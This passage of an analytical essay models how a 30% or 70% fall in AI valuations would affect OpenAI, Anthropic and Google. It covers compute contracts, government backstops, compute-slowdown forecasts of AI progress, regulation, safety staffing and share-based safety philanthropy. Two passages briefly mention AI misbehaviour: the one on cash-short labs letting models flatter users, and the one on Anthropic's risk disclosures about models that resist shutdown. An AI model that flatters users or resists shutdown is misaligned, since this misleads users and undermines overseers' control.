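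OpenAI is in between. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that its current round had taken "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*). After another 30% fall, OpenAI would probably first order less new computing and seek better terms on existing orders. Next it might tighten allowances on its cheaper plans and show more advertisements. It would have little reason to close successful products or shrink its next training run, and none to merge. Anthropic and Google could keep to their plans, though both might become more careful about orders for 2029 and later.

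### Scenario 2: a 70% fall with funding scarce for a year

OpenAI could get through 2027 without raising any money, but if its revenue only doubled, it would end the year with about $11 billion, less than a month's spending. Investors would know this, so OpenAI would have to accept almost any terms they offered. To avoid that, its management would start saving early.

The simplest way for a lab to reduce its computing commitments is to let short rentals end. Microsoft, which is not short of money, has been switching off computing capacity it rented from Oracle after deciding not to renew, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026). Changing a longer contract requires the supplier's consent. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally of signed computing contracts, attributes all of Oracle's roughly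 $300 billion in contracts to OpenAI. Oracle would therefore have good reason to accept slower payments if OpenAI would otherwise default. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how strong its bargaining position is.

Oracle says it already has the money to fulfil its OpenAI contract (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). That protects OpenAI's supply of computing from a shortage of credit, but it also lets Oracle finish the data centres and bill OpenAI for them even if OpenAI can no longer raise the money to pay.

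**Prices and products.** Customers still want AI in this scenario, so OpenAI can raise prices and tighten usage limits. If 50 million subscribers each paid $5 more a month and none left, it would gain $3 billion a year. Doubling its advertising revenue from the rate before the holidays would add another $2 billion. Together, these would cover an eighth of the cash OpenAI expects to burn in 2027. It could also delay its custom chip and consumer device, and close products that use a lot of computing for little revenue.

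**Training.** A lab with a fixed contract pays for its chips whether or not it trains on them, so a smaller training run helps its finances only if it can use the freed chips for something else. In this scenario it can, because customers would pay for the capacity that researchers give up. But the lab would have a weaker model a year later, so OpenAI would probably make this cut late.

A merger would come last, and OpenAI has enough cash that it probably wouldn't be forced into one within a year. Suppliers would more likely take shares instead of some of the money OpenAI owes them. If they took $50 billion of shares after a 70% fall in its valuation, they would own about 12% of the company.

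Anthropic could wait out the year. Ortutay writes that it will probably use up its cash quickly unless it raises more, but if revenue merely held steady, the money would last until about the end of 2030. Anthropic would still have reasons to slow new orders and push for better terms. It would also have enough money to hire researchers from struggling rivals or take over computing contracts they could no longer afford.

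Google would be in a similar position. Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler sees limited near-term risk to large cloud providers from their contracts with OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He thinks companies that only rent out computing could suffer more if the capacity shortage eases, because they borrow at high rates and need constant demand.

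### Scenario 3: a 70% fall in which customers spend less

A 30% cut would reduce OpenAI's annual revenue from November's run rate of about $50 billion to $35 billion. If it still made the $145 billion of payments implied by its plans for 2027, it would burn cash at a rate of $110 billion a year and run out in about nine months. If it held spending at the 2026 level of about $80 billion, its cash would last almost two years. OpenAI would have to start talks with suppliers at once, before trying anything else.

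Anthropic would have much more time, but its contracts are harder to get out of. By AIStockWire's count, it has $218 billion in contracts that it can cancel only in part, on top of those it can't cancel at all. It can leave its minimum-spend agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, but a fall in Anthropic's own sales isn't grounds for leaving.

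Nobody knows how loyal Anthropic's customers would be in a slump. Tully reports that the company has about 11,900 business customers spending more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. More than nine in ten of them therefore reached that level during a boom.

Labs with idle chips would cut prices and loosen usage caps to keep customers, the opposite of what would happen in the second scenario. OpenAI would want more advertising too, but advertisers also spend less in a slump. Labs would close products and dismiss staff sooner, because they could no longer sell the computing those products had been using.

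Training is harder to predict. If demand fell, researchers could use the idle chips at little extra cost, as in Amodei's example of a lab that overestimated demand, so they might have more computing power for some months. Later, as the lab cancelled or postponed new capacity, its training runs would stop growing.

OpenAI would be the most likely of the three to merge or to have its staff hired away in a deal like Microsoft's with Inflection or Google's with Character.AI. Few companies could afford all of OpenAI even at $375 billion, and its suppliers would also be short of money. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so a buyer would need their agreement. They might agree in 2029 if the company was running out of cash.

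Judging by its last slowdown, Google would cut other areas before AI. It announced 12,000 job losses in January 2023, and three months later it merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, to speed up its AI work. Google is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers and investors. If Anthropic struggled to pay, Google would probably rather renegotiate than push it into default, because Google could use any chips Anthropic gave up for Gemini.

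### Whether governments would step in

A government could keep a lab going by guaranteeing its loans, buying its shares or promising to buy its services. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, started an argument about loan guarantees at a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November 2025. She said the company was looking to banks, private investors and perhaps governments to help finance its chips, and spoke of a federal "backstop" that would make lenders more willing.

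Friar wrote within hours that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had confused her point. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout. He wrote that the United States had at least five major frontier companies, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Altman then said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies from bad decisions.

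The denials did not rule out every kind of government support. In a letter to the White House on 27 October, OpenAI had asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. It had also suggested grants and loan guarantees for American manufacturers of data-centre parts. Altman said that helping to build chip factories in the United States was different from guaranteeing a private company's data centres. The distinction is fair, but both kinds of support would lower OpenAI's costs.

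A government guarantee that brought the invented supplier's interest rate from 10% back to 6% would save the supplier about $0.2 billion a year. The government would pay nothing at first, but it could lose most of the $8 billion the supplier borrowed if the supplier and its customer failed.

Sacks's argument is strongest when one lab fails alone, because its customers can move to another, and weaker if several labs and their lenders are in trouble together. Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt Law School warns that the AI boom could end in a crash like the one in the early 2000s or even the one in 2008, according to The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*. In 2008 the US government rescued banks it had not planned to rescue, because it feared their failure would harm everyone else. A government might also refuse to let foreign buyers or bankruptcy courts decide who gets a leading model.

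Politics would make a rescue difficult. Newly elected Democrats are promising to crack down on the industry, Ortutay writes, and the next governors of Texas and Georgia have vowed to stop new data centres. Support for suppliers would be easier to defend than support for a lab. The government could also ask for something in return, as it did in August 2025, when it took about 10% of Intel in exchange for grants, most of which it had already promised.

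### What slower growth in compute would do to progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the most direct estimate of how much a shortage of computing power would delay AI. It measures progress by the "time horizon", a metric from METR, a group that tests AI systems. A model has a 50% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take skilled people an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months.

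Their model has two parts. The time horizon, *Y*, depends on the computing used in training, *C*, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*).

Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need computing. The more a lab spends on experiments, the faster *A* grows, though ideas may become harder to find as it rises. If a lab splits its research computing between training and experiments in fixed proportions, and if both computing and the time horizon have grown at steady rates, then

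growth rate of *Y* = *c* × growth rate of research computing,

where *c* is a constant. Halving the growth of computing halves the growth of the time horizon, because it slows both training and the discovery of better methods.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction of this model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the algorithms stay the same while the computing varies, so the time horizon should rise by a constant percentage for each 1% increase in computing. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation, and 95% after they corrected for inefficient training. They don't consider the result decisive, because the test covered only two families and the gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

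They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending forecast, as reported by The Information in September 2025. Computing would grow at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability would arrive seven years late. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens during the slow years. If the gains from computing level off, a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

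These delays come from planned spending, without a crash, but the formula also applies to a slump. Computing and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate at OpenAI, so *c* is close to 1, which gives the values in the table.

| Research spending | Growth of computing per year | The time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Past trend continues | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Growth rate halves | 1.8 times | 14 months |
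| Flat, chips improve at their usual rate | 1.5 times | 21 months |
| Flat, price of computing halves in a year | 2 times | 12 months |

If spending were flat for one year, as it might be in the second scenario, and then grew at its old pace, every later milestone would arrive about eight months late. A permanent slowdown would cause much longer delays.

If a glut lowered the price of computing (last row), labs with money could buy much more of it, as Google did with unused fibre after the telecom bust. Labs tied to long contracts at fixed prices would gain much less. Anthropic has committed more of its future spending to such contracts than a cautious buyer would want before a crash.

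OpenAI's plans for computing have grown since November 2025, which weakens the forecast. Its July total was about $856 billion by 2030, far above the roughly $350 billion in The Information's headline when the forecast was made. The planned slowdown may therefore come later than Whitfill and colleagues assumed, unless a fall in valuations brings it forward.

The time horizon has also grown faster than its old trend of doubling every seven months. METR put it at about one hour for the best model of February 2025 and about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, when the old trend would have given a little over three hours. The new estimate is very uncertain (6 to 98 hours) because METR had too few hard tasks, but even the low end is well above the trend. Anthropic's research computing seems to have grown about threefold between 2025 and the first half of 2026, which is close to the usual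 pace.

That may mean each unit of computing now brings more progress than before, perhaps because labs have found better ways to train agents. In that case a slump would do more damage, since it would slow a faster trend by the same proportion. Or something other than computing may be driving the gains, and then a slump would matter less.

AI's growing role in research is the main candidate for that other source. Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing limits progress, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems doing research improve AI faster and faster without more chips. When they include human researchers in the model, halving the growth of computing slows progress by about 45% instead of 50%. But human staff at OpenAI grew only 1.6-fold a year, and AI could add research labour much faster. If AI made the research workforce effectively ten times larger every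 year, then by the same equation the time horizon would double in a little over 12 months even if computing did not grow at all.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's business plan as a bet that AI systems will speed up AI research. Those systems would need chips too, both to run on and to test their ideas. They could plausibly soften a slowdown, but it's much less certain that they could make up for the missing computing power. The evidence is too uncertain to support a single figure, so I treat the eight-month delay as the middle of a wide range.

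### A slower race and an opening for regulators

Some people who worry about AI would welcome a crash. In *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (2025), a post to other people concerned about AI risk, Remmelt Ellen argues that labs short of money would struggle to resist coordinated efforts to restrict them, that journalists would turn against companies they had praised, and that the public would be angry about the wasted money. Ellen thought campaigners followed new AI capabilities closely but gave too little attention to the companies' finances.

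An earlier online discussion, *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, had suggested policies to pursue after a crash. One participant wanted to use a lull in lobbying to win controls on large models, enforcement before harm occurs, and international treaties. Ellen proposed requiring companies to get approval before selling a model, with independent auditors checking their safety tests. The 2025 post was less specific, and in a reply to Ellen, Seth Herd objected that it never explained how anyone would take advantage of a crash.

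Ellen bet money on the prediction. Under the terms in Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Ellen pays $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026 and receives $25,000 if there is one. A crash requires two of three results: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or a quarter in which Nvidia sells less than $8.5 billion of data-centre products. Both labs' revenue is many times these limits, so Ellen has almost certainly lost. The terms depend only on sales, so the second scenario, in which valuations fall 70% but customers stay, would not have counted as a crash.

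Whether lawmakers would use a crash to regulate AI matters more to the argument than when the crash happens. The telecom bust led to a major law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed four days after WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002. But the act dealt with false accounting, because that had angered the public. After an AI crash, lawmakers might concentrate on misleading run rates and hidden debts. Some might loosen other rules to protect jobs and investment.

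A fall could also slow development without any new law. Ortutay reports that Amodei said in September that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, but Anthropic has made clear that it won't do so alone. A shortage of money would remove part of that problem by affecting most labs at once, though not equally. Google and companies with state support could keep spending, so the leaders might change while the labs kept competing. A delay of eight months is useful only if researchers and regulators use it for safety work, and they might be losing their own funding.

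### Safety staff and testing

No general slump has yet hit the frontier labs, so the evidence about safety teams comes from cuts that companies made for other reasons. Microsoft dismissed the last members of its ethics and society team in early 2023, as part of 10,000 job cuts, according to the newsletter Platformer. The team had about 30 people at its peak. Microsoft kept a separate office that wrote its responsible AI rules, and was investing billions of dollars in OpenAI at the same time.

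Labs can neglect safety work even when money is easy to raise, and a sharp fall in valuations would add to the pressure they already face. OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but it dissolved the team in May 2024, when it had no shortage of investors. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power.

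Cutting safety staff is unlikely to save a lab much money. Suppose it employs 200 safety researchers at $1 million each, or $200 million a year. If its revenue is $50 billion a year and a new model would raise that by 10%, each month of extra testing before release costs it more than $400 million in sales. A lab short of cash would therefore gain more by shortening its tests than by dismissing researchers. Shortening tests is also easier to do quietly, since outsiders notice when researchers leave.

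The effect on products would depend on the kind of fall. In the second scenario, computing is scarce and a lab has reason to discourage heavy use. In the third, it has idle chips and needs every subscriber, so the cost of serving long conversations, which now gives it a reason not to encourage them, almost disappears. In October 2025, when money was plentiful, OpenAI set a target for more daily users because a safer model was less popular. A lab that was losing customers would be more tempted to let its models flatter users and to run more intrusive advertising.

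### Donations that depend on share prices

Much of the money that could pay for independent safety research is in shares of the companies that the research would study. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of this money at Anthropic.

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company. Employees have also pledged shares, and Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one they give. TechCrunch valued the fund, the pledges and the matching shares at about $156 billion when the share price was roughly $95. At the record close of 3 December they would have been worth about $199 billion, and a 70% fall from that price would leave about $60 billion. The seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but the prospectus calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of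 intent.

Only part of this money will go to AI safety. The fund has not announced a timetable or its main recipients, and employees also support causes such as global health and animal welfare. Still, some of the money matters a good deal to the field. Pollard reports that Coefficient Giving, whose founders were early investors in Anthropic, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including AI safety. It has already increased one commitment because it expects much more money.

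A fall before next spring would do the most harm, because most employees could not yet have given their shares away. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to give theirs. Shareholders might also object to the matching programme, but they don't have the votes to end it. *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, by Weinberg, drew attention to the programme's cost before the listing.

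Charities faced a similar loss of funding in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The staff of its Future Fund resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised, including some for AI safety. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists had since learned not to depend too heavily on one funder. But having many funders would protect a charity less if their wealth were all in AI shares, because they would lose it at the same time.

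This is a problem for Ellen's plan, because the campaigners best placed to use a crash might be short of money when it came. Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, and other groups hope for donations from Anthropic's staff. Groups that save part of their donations, or persuade donors to sell shares early, would be much better off.

### Who would own the work afterwards

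A merger could put a lab's research under an owner that has to disclose less about it. As a listed company, Anthropic must publish its own accounts and warn investors about important risks, including models that resist shutdown. If Google bought it, most of that information could no longer be published separately, because Google is far larger and does not report the cost of developing Gemini on its own. Google would also have no obvious reason to keep the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses most of Anthropic's directors. A deal that only hired the staff and licensed the models would leave the trust in place but with little to oversee.

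A rich owner could make a lab safer in one respect. Google's researchers do not depend on the next funding round, so their managers can delay a model for more tests. But Google also competes for customers, and after a sharp fall it would have fewer rivals whose published results outsiders could compare with its own.
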